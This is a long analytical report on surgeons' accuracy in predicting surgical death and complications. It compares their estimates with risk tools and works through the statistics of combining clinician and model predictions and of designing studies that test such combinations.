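Surgeons' C-statistic for death ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 in the eight studies that reported it, and was below 0.80 in five of them. The highest value came from a study of 163 emergency patients, of whom about 15 died. Anaesthetists in the same study did equally well, at 0.91. The clinical teams in Wong and colleagues' study reached 0.89, near the top of the surgeons' range, probably helped by the study's many low-risk patients.

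Surgeons predicted complications around the time of surgery less well, with C-statistics from 0.64 to 0.78 in seven studies. One reason may be that "any complication" covers events with little in common, from a urinary infection to a stroke. Surgeons also seem to predict more severe outcomes better. In Woodfield, Pettigrew and Plank's study, surgeons' predictions had a C-statistic of 0.74 for death, 0.67 for major complications and 0.64 for all complications.

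Yang, Mullan and colleagues suggest that surgeons predict better when asked about a specific complication, but whether they do depends on the complication. In Huckaby and colleagues' study, the C-statistic was 0.87 for more than 48 hours on a ventilator, 0.80 for kidney failure and 0.51 for infection inside the abdomen, which is close to guessing. Surgeons may predict ventilation well because they can often see before an emergency operation that a patient will not breathe unaided for some time, whereas an infection depends more on what happens later.

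Surgeons have also been poor at predicting anastomotic leak, in which a join between two ends of bowel comes apart. In both studies that Dilaver and colleagues found, surgeons expected about half as many leaks as occurred and ranked patients' risk no better than chance. This is partly because surgeons usually don't make a join they expect to leak, so the patients in these studies were those whose joins the surgeon already trusted.

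The same problem affects the whole literature to some degree, because almost every study includes only patients who had surgery. If surgeons correctly judge some patients too ill for an operation and turn them away, the studies don't count those judgements. The remaining patients seem more alike to the surgeon, so they are harder to rank. The published C-statistics may therefore understate how well surgeons can distinguish between all the patients referred to them.

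### Why surgeons expect too many deaths

Yang, Mullan and colleagues measure calibration by dividing the average predicted risk by the observed rate, a ratio they call mean calibration. A value above 1 means that surgeons overestimated risk. In one study of 317 heart operations, surgeons predicted an average risk of death of 8.3%, but 5.4% of patients died, so mean calibration was 1.54.

The reviewers could calculate this ratio for deaths in six studies, and surgeons overestimated in five, with ratios from 1.54 to 2.19. The sixth study deserves little weight because surgeons judged only 30 written case summaries, and a death rate of 7% means that only two of those patients died. If one of the two had survived, the same estimates would have been too high. The review gives this study's ratio as 0.73 in the text and 0.68 in a table. The 0.68 may be a copying error, since the table gives the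 same figure for complications.

The size of the overestimate is less certain than its direction. Dilaver and colleagues report average predictions for two further studies, which Yang, Mullan and colleagues left out of their calculation. Surgeons predicted average mortality of 11% in one study, where 9.2% of patients died, and 10.8% in the other, where 10.5% died. The ratios of predicted to actual mortality are about 1.20 and 1.03.

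Yang, Mullan and colleagues suggest that surgeons asked about 30-day mortality may instinctively think of a longer period. Three studies compared surgeons' predictions with mortality at more than one time point.

| Patients | Period surgeons were asked about | Mean calibration at 30 days | Mean calibration later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 heart operations | Not stated | 1.97 | 1.09 at 180 days |
| 5,099 heart operations | Not stated | 1.64 | 0.76 at 1 year |
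| 537 leg amputations, consultants | 30 days and 1 year, separately | 1.81 | 1.24 at 1 year |
| 537 leg amputations, trainees | 30 days and 1 year, separately | 2.16 | 1.30 at 1 year |

The heart surgery results are weak evidence for this idea. Deaths accumulate over time, so any single prediction that is too high at 30 days will match the death rate at some later date, whatever period the surgeon had in mind. The amputation study is a better test because consultants made separate predictions for 30 days and one year. Their average predicted risk was roughly 18% at 30 days, when 10% of patients had died, and 35% at one year, when 28% had died. They clearly distinguished between the two periods and still overestimated 30-day mortality by about 80%. Confusion about the period cannot explain this result, though it may explain some of the error in studies that did not state a period.

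Another suggestion is that surgeons exaggerate risk out of caution. If so, they should overestimate it more for planned operations, where there is time to reconsider, and the study of 181 heart operations found that they did. In a separate study of abdominal surgery, mean calibration was 1.29 for planned operations and 0.79 for emergencies. Yang, Mullan and colleagues say these figures refer to mortality, but Dilaver and colleagues say the surgeons were predicting complications.

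These results could also arise if surgeons keep their estimates too close to the middle, overestimating risk for low-risk patients and underestimating it for high-risk ones. Dilaver and colleagues note that heart surgeons rarely called patients low-risk, even those who were. Since most patients are at low risk, avoiding very low estimates would raise the average estimate. Mean calibration cannot distinguish this pattern from a tendency to overestimate risk for all patients, but a calibration plot could.

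Surgeons may also remember deaths more readily than uneventful recoveries. If that were the main reason they overestimated deaths, one might expect them to overestimate other memorable bad outcomes too, but they underestimated leaks.

Surgeons' psychology may not explain all of the excess. In all three heart surgery studies with calibration figures, the risk tool also predicted too many deaths, by 22% to 30%. Calibration drift or extra care for high-risk patients could explain this, and either would make the surgeons look too pessimistic as well. Even so, the surgeons' average predictions were 25% to 60% higher than the tool's.

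Surgeons do not consistently overestimate or underestimate the risk of complications. Of six studies, two found mean calibration close to 1, two found underestimates and two found overestimates. The most extreme value, 4.94, came from a study of hip fractures in which three surgeons marked risk on a line. About 10% of patients had a complication, so the average mark must have been near the middle. The surgeons may have meant that the risk was typical for a hip fracture, rather than 50%. In *Accuracy of the Surgeons’ Clinical Prediction of Postoperative Major Complications*, Woodfield, Sagar and colleagues (2017) found that eight of 58 surgeons did not treat such a line as an even scale. The marks can be used to rank patients, but reading them as percentages is risky.

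When surgeons estimate risk as a percentage, the mean estimate is the right average to compare with the death rate, because the expected number of deaths is the sum of the individual risks. In the study by Huckaby and colleagues, the mean estimate was 17%, which implies about 25 deaths among the 150 patients, and 23 died. They conclude that the surgeons underestimated mortality, because the median estimate was 9% and 15% of patients died. The median was well below the mean because most patients had low estimates and a few had very high ones. Forecaster A in the earlier table of six patients, whose median risk was 11.5%, would also seem to underestimate mortality by this comparison, despite predicting exactly the right number of deaths.

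### Surgeons against risk tools

In every mortality study that Yang, Mullan and colleagues reviewed, at least one risk tool discriminated better than the surgeons. Where tools did better, their C-statistic averaged 0.05 higher, which means they ranked about five more pairs of patients correctly in every 100. Five studies found a statistically significant difference.

Several features of these studies favour the tools. One research team built its tool using the same patients it tested the surgeons on, and the tool's advantage was no longer significant in a separate group. The largest gap, 0.98 against 0.85, comes from the set of 30 case summaries, which included two deaths and which surgeons had to judge without examining the patients. The amputation study tested many tools, which made it likely that at least one would beat the surgeons. In that study, SORT had a C-statistic of 0.72, compared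 with 0.79 for the consultants, and predicted only 55% of the deaths that occurred.

Some surgeons may also have seen the scores they were being compared with before making their "unaided" estimates, which could bias the results in their favour. Only four of the 27 studies in Dilaver and colleagues' earlier review blinded surgeons to those scores.

Huckaby and colleagues' study, which is not among the 34 in the review, is in some respects a fairer comparison. The surgeons made predictions for patients they were about to operate on, and most did not routinely use risk calculators. For death within 30 days, the surgeons' C-statistic was 0.843, compared with 0.848 for POTTER and 0.815 for the American College of Surgeons calculator. There were only 23 deaths, so the confidence intervals are wide (0.77 to 0.92 for surgeons and 0.78 to 0.91 for POTTER), and a difference as large as the average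 in the review is still possible. The study also took place at a referral centre with many transplant patients and transfers, whose histories a calculator captures poorly. POTTER might do better on simpler patients, and surgeons elsewhere might not match it.

In the same study, surgeons ranked patients by risk of kidney failure better than POTTER did, with a C-statistic of 0.80 compared with 0.72, but they overestimated the risk. Their average estimate was 19%, while 10% of patients had kidney failure. Their Brier score was 0.093, slightly worse than the 0.090 from giving everyone a risk of 10%. POTTER predicted far too few cases but still had a better Brier score, 0.068.

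In the review's studies of complications, tools ranked patients better in five comparisons and surgeons did in two. Surgeons were better calibrated in two of the three studies that allowed a comparison. In a study of 216 patients, the surgeons' C-statistic was 0.70 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.78) and the College calculator's was 0.83 (0.80 to 0.85). Yang, Mullan and colleagues include these figures in their table but state that no study found a significant difference between surgeons and tools, which is hard to accept because the intervals do not overlap. In its announcement of the 216-patient study, the American College of Surgeons also describes surgeons' intuition as the weaker predictor.

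The review found only two studies that compared a machine-learning tool with surgeons. In one, POTTER had a C-statistic of 0.88, against 0.84 for surgeons reading case summaries. That trial also tested what happened when surgeons saw POTTER's prediction. In the other, which had only 25 patients, the tool scored 0.86 and a single surgeon scored 0.92. Yang, Mullan and colleagues call the AI tools "unremarkable". That is a reasonable description of two small studies, but they provide little evidence about larger models such as MySurgeryRisk.

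### Experience

One would expect consultants to predict better than trainees, and in three of the four studies with C-statistics in the newer review they did.

| Outcome predicted | Consultants | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of leg amputation | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Complications within 30 days of leg amputation | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Repeat amputation surgery within 30 days | 0.81 | 0.70 |
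| Complications in a study of 216 patients | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Complications in a study of 286 patients | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Major complications in Woodfield, Sagar and colleagues' study | 0.76 | 0.82 (senior), 0.85 (junior) |

The amputation results suggest that experience helps most with questions that require specialist knowledge, such as whether the patient will need another operation. By one year, the consultants' lead had shrunk to 0.01 for death and 0.02 for repeat surgery. In the studies of 216 and 286 patients, the trainees' confidence intervals were wide enough to include the consultants' scores.

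Woodfield, Sagar and colleagues found the reverse, with the most junior surgeons predicting best. Yang, Mullan and colleagues discount this because 24 surgeons made 92% of the predictions. But Dilaver and colleagues, whose review includes older studies, found a trend in favour of trainees in three of four studies. In Woodfield, Pettigrew and Plank's study, consultants and trainees predicted equally well. Overall, the evidence that senior surgeons predict better is weak. Comparisons can also mislead if consultants take on the more complex patients, who may be harder to rank.

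Huckaby and colleagues report no significant difference between the mortality estimates of surgeons with at least five years in practice and those of newer surgeons. This does not show that experience makes no difference to accuracy, because two groups can give equally high estimates and differ in how often they are right.

### Feedback

Experience may help less than expected because surgeons seldom learn how accurate their predictions were. A surgeon who does 200 operations a year, at the 1.4% mortality that Wong and colleagues observed, will see about three deaths. That is too few to show whether patients judged to have a 2% risk die at that rate, even if the surgeon wrote down every estimate. Surgeons get more practice at predicting common complications. In a study of thyroid surgery that Dilaver and colleagues describe, surgeons predicted low blood calcium (28.3% of patients) better than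 permanent damage to the parathyroid glands (2.5%).

In a three-phase study of 859 patients, Woodfield, Sagar and colleagues tested whether feedback would improve surgeons' predictions. Surgeons first marked the risk of a major complication on a single line. In the second phase, they used six scales for different kinds of risk, which made no difference to their preoperative predictions. The researchers then showed them in detail how accurate their past predictions had been and asked them to predict outcomes for new patients. The C-statistic for preoperative predictions rose from 0.78 to 0.90.

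This is a large improvement, but the study had no control group, and the patients differed between phases, with a complication rate of 24.1% in the first and 15.8% in the last. In Dilaver and colleagues' figures, POSSUM, an older risk score, also improved, from 0.76 to 0.79. POSSUM is a fixed formula that feedback cannot change, so its gain suggests that the later patients were somewhat easier to rank. Subtracting that gain leaves an improvement of about 0.09 for the surgeons.

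Some of that remainder may reflect how surgeons used the line. If one surgeon marks an average patient at 20 millimetres and another at 50, pooling their predictions lowers the C-statistic even when each ranks their own patients perfectly. Feedback that led surgeons to use the line in the same way would raise the pooled C-statistic without making any of them better at ranking patients. This would still be useful, because patients and colleagues need an estimate to mean the same thing whoever gives it. A trial that gave feedback to only half the surgeons, and reported results for each surgeon, could separate more uniform use of the line from better ranking.

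### Disagreement about the same patient

Surgeons can disagree widely about the same patient. *Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* (2016) describes an online study in which 767 American surgeons read the same four cases: a loss of blood supply to the bowel, gastrointestinal bleeding, a bowel obstruction and appendicitis. They estimated the chances of serious complications and of recovery, with and without surgery. The narrowest range of answers to any question was 4% to 100%.

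A few careless or eccentric replies among the 767 could produce such a range, so it exaggerates the typical disagreement. The researchers had also chosen cases in which the best treatment was uncertain, and the surgeons could not examine the patients. But the differences in surgeons' estimates were related to whether they recommended surgery. Surgeons whose estimate of operative risk was one standard deviation above the mean were about 30 percentage points less likely to recommend it than those one standard deviation below. Differences in perceived risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in whether surgeons would operate.

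Studies that pool surgeons' predictions can hide this disagreement. Suppose two surgeons each treat 100 similar patients with a true risk of 15%, and one always predicts 5% while the other always predicts 25%. Their combined mean calibration is a perfect 1.0, although every prediction is wrong by 10 percentage points. Few of the studies in Yang, Mullan and colleagues' review report how many surgeons took part, and Huckaby and colleagues did not test whether their surgeons would have agreed about the same patient. The accuracy figures in this literature are therefore averages across surgeons, and a patient's own surgeon may be considerably more or less accurate.

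## When combining two predictions can beat the better one

Risk tools usually rank patients a little better than surgeons do, so it is unclear whether a hospital with a good tool gains anything by also asking the surgeon. Psychologists have argued over a similar question since Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954.

### Meehl and the broken leg

Meehl compared how well experts and formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a student would get good grades. The formulas, some of them little more than tables of past outcomes, usually did at least as well as the experts. Seventy years later, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, still describe statistical models as often more accurate than experts on average.

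A group's rate is the best available guess at a patient's risk unless somebody knows how that patient differs from the rest of the group. Meehl's book quotes an objection from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. A surgeon could say the same about a patient whose predicted risk from SORT is 3.2%.

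In Meehl's most famous example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one means he won't go. In surgery, the equivalent might be a patient with a predicted risk of 2%, whose surgeon phones another hospital and learns that the patient's heart stopped during the last anaesthetic. The surgeon has private information, meaning a fact that predicts the outcome and that the model never received.

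Having such facts does not guarantee a better forecast. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* summarises a study in which 14 counsellors predicted students' grades. Eleven were less accurate than a regression formula, and the other three were not significantly better. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to do worse than the formula, although this result was only borderline significant. Knowing the prediction did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

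### Complementarity and augmentation

The counsellors' results show why "the combination helped" can mean two different things. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for complementarity as an inequality, which for a clinician and a model is:

L(hybrid) < min{L(clinician), L(model)}

L is the loss, any measure of error where lower is better, such as the Brier score. Augmentation requires only that L(aided clinician) < L(unaided clinician). Suppose surgeons have a Brier score of 0.12 alone and 0.10 after seeing a model's estimates, while the model alone scores 0.09. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the surgeons improved but the model alone would have given their patients more accurate estimates. The weaker counsellors were in much the same position.

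Complementarity is still a modest standard. A drop in the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0899 satisfies the inequality, however much extra time the surgeons spent. Two poor forecasters also satisfy it if their combined predictions are slightly less poor. Ferrario and colleagues add that an overall gain can hide a loss in one group of patients, and that nobody can check the inequality until the outcomes are known. They would treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as whether it stays accurate when the model changes.

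### The best weight for a weaker forecaster

The simplest hybrid prediction is a weighted average. Suppose a clinician and a model estimate the same quantity, and neither is too high or too low on average. The clinician's errors have standard deviation s_H, the model's have standard deviation s_A, and the correlation between them is r. If the clinician's estimate gets weight w and the model's gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the hybrid is:

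V = w²·s_H² + (1 − w)²·s_A² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_H·s_A

Averaging helps because squaring two fractions makes the first two terms small. The last term grows with r, because averaging cannot remove errors that both forecasters make. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the best weight for the clinician:

w = (s_A² − r·s_H·s_A) / (s_H² + s_A² − 2r·s_H·s_A)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless both forecasters always make the same error. The weight is therefore positive only if r is below s_A/s_H. When the model is the better predictor, that ratio is less than 1, and the clinician should get no weight if r is at or above it.

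If a model has s_A = 1, a clinician has s_H = 1.5, and r is 0.4, the numerator is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the denominator is 2.25 + 1 − 1.2 = 2.05, so the clinician's best weight is about 0.20. The error variance falls from 1 for the model alone to about 0.92, an 8% reduction, even though the clinician's own error variance is more than twice the model's. But simply averaging the two estimates would raise the variance to about 1.11, which is worse than using the model alone. In this example, including the clinician's estimate helps only if its weight is below about 0.39.

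| Error correlation r | Clinician's best weight | Error variance at best weight | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 0 (no positive weight helps) | 1.00 | 1.41 |

At r = 0.8, V equals 1 + 0.4w + 0.85w², which rises as soon as w is above zero. V is smallest at a weight of −0.24, which means the hybrid should be lower than both predictions when the clinician's estimate is higher than the model's. A regression could assign this weight and reduce the variance to about 0.95, but few clinicians would accept the reasoning, and a small error in estimating r could make the hybrid worse than the model alone.

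If a clinician makes all the model's errors and adds some random ones, r equals the cut-off, s_A/s_H (0.67 here), and the best weight for the clinician's prediction is zero. That prediction should get weight only if it avoids some of the model's errors.

The formula assumes unbiased estimates, but surgeons tend to overestimate the risk of death. If a clinician's estimates are too high by b on average, the bias adds (w·b)² to the hybrid's squared error. With b = 1 and a weight of w = 0.20, that is about 0.04, or half the gain in the example. It is better to correct the bias before averaging.

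Researchers also cannot observe a patient's true risk, only whether the patient died. Suppose every patient has a true risk of 15%, and the model's estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points and the clinician's by 7.5, with their errors again correlated at r = 0.4. When one of these patients dies, both estimates look badly wrong, mostly because of chance. If researchers compared the estimates with actual deaths, they would find an error correlation of about 0.98. The clinician's best weight would still be 0.20, because the variance due to chance cancels out of the formula. But combining the estimates would only improve the Brier score from the model's 0.1300 to 0.1298. A real benefit from combining predictions in surgery could easily be too small for a study to detect, and a high error correlation does not by itself show that the clinician's estimate adds nothing.

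### Private information and uncorrelated error

A clinician can avoid the model's errors by having information the model lacks, or by making different mistakes with the same information. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022) list both as differences between people and models in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*. Their example of different information is a doctor who can see the patient, whose appearance is hard to turn into data for a model. They also describe differences in processing. People reason about causes, which lets them draw conclusions from very few cases but also leads them to see causes that are not there. Models are better at detecting small differences in numbers.

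Averaging two predictions partly cancels out their errors when those errors differ. If a model gives kidney function too little weight and a surgeon gives it too much, the average of their predictions may be about right. A hospital could get some of this benefit by averaging two models built in different ways, but a second model that uses the same records would not add information that only the surgeon has.

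Private information must also add to what the model's predictions already show about the outcome. Guo and colleagues define its value as the improvement an ideal decision-maker could achieve by using both the human's decisions and the model's predictions instead of the predictions alone. On this definition, a surgeon's knowledge that a patient is frail has little value if the anaesthetist has already chosen a higher ASA class because of it. The same approach can measure what the model could add to the surgeon's decisions. In an online experiment by Guo and colleagues, people improved more on their unaided decisions when the model gave them more information that those decisions did not already contain.

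When a doctor and a model independently flag the same patient, the chance of disease can be much higher than the average of their separate estimates. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people. The doctor and the model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both raise a flag and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. Averaging their separate estimates would still give 6.5%, because averaging treats them as two readings of the same evidence. A good combination therefore depends on whether the two have seen the same evidence, as well as on how accurate each one is.

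Rastogi and colleagues note that a person and a model may be predicting different things, so disagreement does not always mean that the clinician knows something extra. In their example, a hospital tool used patients' healthcare costs to stand in for their need for care, which led to worse decisions for black patients. Similarly, a surgeon who is thinking about survival to one year will disagree with a model of 30-day mortality even if both are right, and the average of their numbers would not estimate either outcome.

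### Counting the same evidence twice

SORT uses the anaesthetist's own ASA class, so an anaesthetist who raises their estimate after seeing a high SORT result is counting some of the same evidence twice. Economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent.

Amin and colleagues work out what it costs. In their theory, many small clues of roughly equal value bear on the quantity to be predicted. The clinician has some of them and the model has others. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the clinician already has. They measure the accuracy of a source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. The precision is τ_H for the clinician's clues, τ_A for the model's and τ_0 for what everybody knows about the average patient. A clinician who ignores the overlap has an average squared error of:

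1/T + 2λ·τ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The first part is the error the clinician would have if the evidence were independent. The second part is the extra error caused by the overlap. Nobody could avoid some of this extra error, because repeated clues add no new information.

For example, let τ_0 and τ_H both be 1 and let the clinician already have two-thirds of the model's clues. The formulas give these average squared errors for three models of increasing precision:

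| Precision of model | Clinician alone | Model alone | Aided clinician who ignores overlap | Aided clinician who allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weakest model makes the clinician's predictions slightly worse. Its new information would reduce the error by 0.017, but double-counting increases it by 0.024. With the middle model, the aided clinician predicts better than either the unaided clinician or the model alone, which is called complementarity. With the strongest model, seeing the estimate still helps the clinician, but using the model alone would be better.

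Double-counting makes estimates too extreme. Suppose the middle model and the clinician's evidence both indicate a value 3 units above the average patient. A clinician who ignores the overlap between them will settle on 2 units above average, whereas the best estimate is about 1.6.

Amin and colleagues show that when less than half of a model's information overlaps with the clinician's, seeing the model's prediction helps even a clinician who ignores the overlap. When more than half overlaps, a weak model makes that clinician's predictions worse. Above a higher limit, three-quarters in this example, such a clinician can never beat both the model and the unaided clinician. They argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as a model improves, provided it keeps using the same kinds of data. A new source, such as the electrical signal from an electrocardiogram, could change the overlap. They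 advise developers to train models to predict what clinicians miss.

They also conclude that if models keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, relying on the model alone will eventually be best. This follows from strong assumptions, including that the clinician knows exactly how accurate each source is and makes only one kind of mistake. Training or a better display might correct that mistake. The theory also uses normally distributed quantities and squared error, whereas a surgical patient either dies or survives. A clinician who allowed for the overlap would always add something, as the last column of the table shows, though only 0.002 with the strongest model.

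Correlation neglect seems to occur in medicine. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists did not account for the correlation between their own information and an AI system's predictions. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, a mistake that Amin and colleagues leave out of their theory. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI system, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Radiologists and AI systems use the same image, so their information may overlap more than a surgeon's and a risk model's.

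### When the model's accuracy is uncertain

The weighting formula requires s_A, s_H and r, which a hospital that has just bought a model will not know. Its surgeons can compare the model's estimates with their own immediately, but they need patient outcomes to judge how accurate either set is. Because few patients die, collecting enough outcomes takes time.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who knows how accurate their own estimates are and how often the model agrees with them, but not how closely the model's predictions match the true outcomes. They look for a way of using the model that cannot be worse, on average, than ignoring it, and is better in at least some of the situations the person considers possible. They call this complementarity, but this report calls it augmentation because they compare the result only with the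 human alone.

If the person knew everything about the model's accuracy, any new information in its predictions would be useful. Without that knowledge, the person can still use the model safely if its predictions track the truth to at least some minimum degree and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own. To do this, they remove the part of the model's prediction that their own estimate already implies, then adjust their estimate slightly based on what is left.

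If the errors are positively correlated, the test becomes:

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error)

Here γ is the largest covariance the person considers possible between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the model's predictions and the truth. If δ is 0.3 and half the variation in a surgeon's estimates is error, γ must be below 0.15. If only 20% of the variation is error, γ must be below 0.06. Surgeons who make more accurate estimates therefore have less reason to trust an untested model, unless they know that it makes different mistakes from theirs.

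Surgeons and a surgical model probably make positively correlated errors, because both rely heavily on facts such as the patient's age and whether the patient has sepsis. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between people's errors and language models' errors on questions outside medicine. On a benchmark of forecasting questions, the correlation was 0.96. Some of this may come from comparing both sets of predictions with the same yes-or-no outcomes, as in the 15% example. The correlation was 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

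They also tried to make the language models' errors more different from people's, for example by instructing the models to take a contrarian view. This produced a negative correlation only once, on the social science experiments. The hybrid's squared error there was about 6% lower than that of the human forecasts alone after recalibration. Ordinary risk models cannot be instructed this way, but their developers could choose different inputs.

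Both theories assume a fairly sophisticated user. Someone who double-counts evidence would not get the benefit Byun and Wilder guarantee, because their method depends on first removing the overlapping evidence.

### The case against adjusting the model

Sceptics accept the broken-leg example but think such cases are too rare to justify letting clinicians adjust every estimate. Meehl took roughly this position in a 1957 essay, where he advised people to overrule a formula when the reason was as clear as a broken leg, but otherwise to do so very seldom.

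Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose a model's predictions have an average squared error of 1 for 990 of 1,000 patients. For each of the other 10, the model lacks a decisive fact and its prediction is off by 5 units, giving a squared error of 25. The total squared error is 990 + 250 = 1,240. If a clinician notices all 10, reduces their squared error to 1 each, and leaves the other predictions unchanged, the total falls to 1,000.

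Suppose the clinician also adjusts the other 990 estimates up or down by about half a unit, for reasons unrelated to the model's errors. Each adjustment adds 0.25 on average, so the total rises to about 1,248, slightly worse than the model alone, even though the clinician was right about every decisive fact. Inconsistency of this size is plausible given how widely surgeons disagree about the same written case, although that disagreement does not show how much any one surgeon's estimates vary from day to day.

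False alarms also add error. In this example, correctly overruling the model reduces the squared error by 24, while moving an ordinary patient's estimate by 5 units for a reason that turns out not to matter increases it by 25 on average. A clinician who makes changes this large therefore has to be right slightly more than half the time to reduce error overall.

Giving the clinician's opinion a constant weight does not solve the problem. A clinician who always moves a fifth of the way from the model's estimate towards their own will correct only about a fifth of the model's error when they have decisive information missing from the model. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesises that people tend to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information. If so, they adjust too much in ordinary cases and too little in the rare ones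 where they know better.

Evidence from other fields partly supports the sceptics. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams on average performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) and found that the best policy was to let the AI system decide the cases in which it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who could see its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People gave the predictions too little weight mainly because they were overconfident about their own information.

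Rastogi and colleagues object that many experiments gave people little chance of adding anything. Some used untrained online workers for tasks that required expertise, and others gave people and models the same information. A surgeon who has examined the patient is better placed to contribute than the people in either kind of experiment. Decisive facts may also be more common in surgery than Meehl's example suggests. Cirrhosis, a recent heart attack and an unusually difficult operation may each be rare, but a surgeon who sees hundreds of patients a year will meet many of them.

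If 5% of patients in the invented example had a decisive fact, instead of 1%, the clinician's corrections would save 1,200 units and the unnecessary adjustments would lose about 240. The sceptics' conclusion therefore depends on how often surgeons have information the model lacks and how consistently they handle the remaining cases. A surgeon could make fewer unnecessary adjustments by accepting the model's estimate unless they can name a specific fact it did not receive. This rule would also discourage double-counting, because a surgeon who wanted to raise the estimate for age or ASA class would see that SORT had already used both.

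## How studies test whether the combination is better

A study of hybrid prediction can score the clinician's estimates, the model's and the hybrid's. To show complementarity, it has to score all three on the same patients with the same measure of accuracy.

### Three comparisons

Suppose surgeons have an AUROC of 0.78 on their own and 0.83 after seeing a model's estimates, while the model alone has 0.86.

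| Comparison | Difference in AUROC | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Aided surgeon against unaided surgeon | +0.05 | Whether the model helps the surgeon |
| Aided surgeon against model | −0.03 | Whether the surgeon improves on the model |
| Unaided surgeon against model | −0.08 | Which of the two is harder to beat |

Researchers who never score the model alone can report only the first row, which shows that surgeons predict better with the model's help. This is augmentation, but without the model's own score, readers may mistake it for complementarity, in which surgeon and model together predict better than either alone. The hospital would have ranked its patients more accurately by using the model's estimates unchanged.

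Comparing the unaided surgeon's predictions with the model's shows which are more accurate, and therefore which the combination has to beat. This comparison does not show whether the less accurate predictions contain useful information that the others lack.

Fritz, King and colleagues (2022), in *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, describe Periop ORACLE, a trial that mainly compares clinicians who see a model's predictions with clinicians who don't. They chose the sample size by assuming that aided clinicians would match the model's published AUROC, which was 0.91 for death. If their assumptions had held, the trial would have shown that aided clinicians did better than unaided ones but only as well as the model. They also planned to report monthly figures for the model's own accuracy, so readers could roughly compare aided clinicians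 with the model alone.

A model's published AUROC is a poor substitute for measuring its performance on the study's own patients, because the AUROC can differ even within one hospital. The ORACLE team's model for predicting acute kidney injury scored 0.80 in patients from 2012 to 2016. A retrained version scored 0.90 in patients at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020, after the hospital had changed its record system and the recorded rate of kidney injury had doubled.

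### Four study designs

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a combined model to recorded estimates | Whether judgement contains information that the model lacks | What clinicians would do with the model's estimate |
| Ask the same clinician before and after advice | How far each estimate moves, and whether it moves closer to the truth | Whether a second look without advice would have helped as much |
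| Randomise clinicians or cases to advice | Whether advice makes estimates more accurate | Whether patients do better |
| Run a live trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do better | Whether better prediction is the reason |

Researchers can fit a model that combines the two predictions, as Wong and colleagues did with SORT and the clinical team's risk band. This doesn't change patients' care, and the study can include thousands of patients.

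A fitted combination can also provide a benchmark for the other designs. Guo and colleagues recommend comparing people with the best performance that the available information allows, instead of judging them only by hindsight. If a fitted combination reached an AUROC of 0.88 in the example above, the aided surgeons at 0.83 would have failed to use some of the useful information they had. If it reached only 0.86, the surgeons would have had little to add to the model's ranking.

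Asking the same surgeon for an estimate before and after seeing the model's prediction removes differences between surgeons and between patients from the comparison. It also lets researchers measure the weight of advice, which is how far the surgeon moves towards the model's estimate. A surgeon who goes from 10% to 16% after seeing a prediction of 20% has moved 60% of the way. But surgeons may improve just by looking at a case again, and they may be reluctant to change a number they have just committed to. Researchers can check for the effect of a second look by giving some surgeons one without the model. The reluctance is harder to remove, and it matters because surgeons in ordinary practice may see the model's estimate before forming an opinion.

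In the Periop ORACLE trial, anaesthesia clinicians in a telemedicine room at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis review the records of patients whose operations have just begun. When a clinician opens the review form, software randomly assigns that case to be reviewed with or without the model's display. The clinician then rates the risks of death and kidney injury on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". Because the scale has no percentages, the trial can test how well clinicians rank patients by risk but not their calibration.

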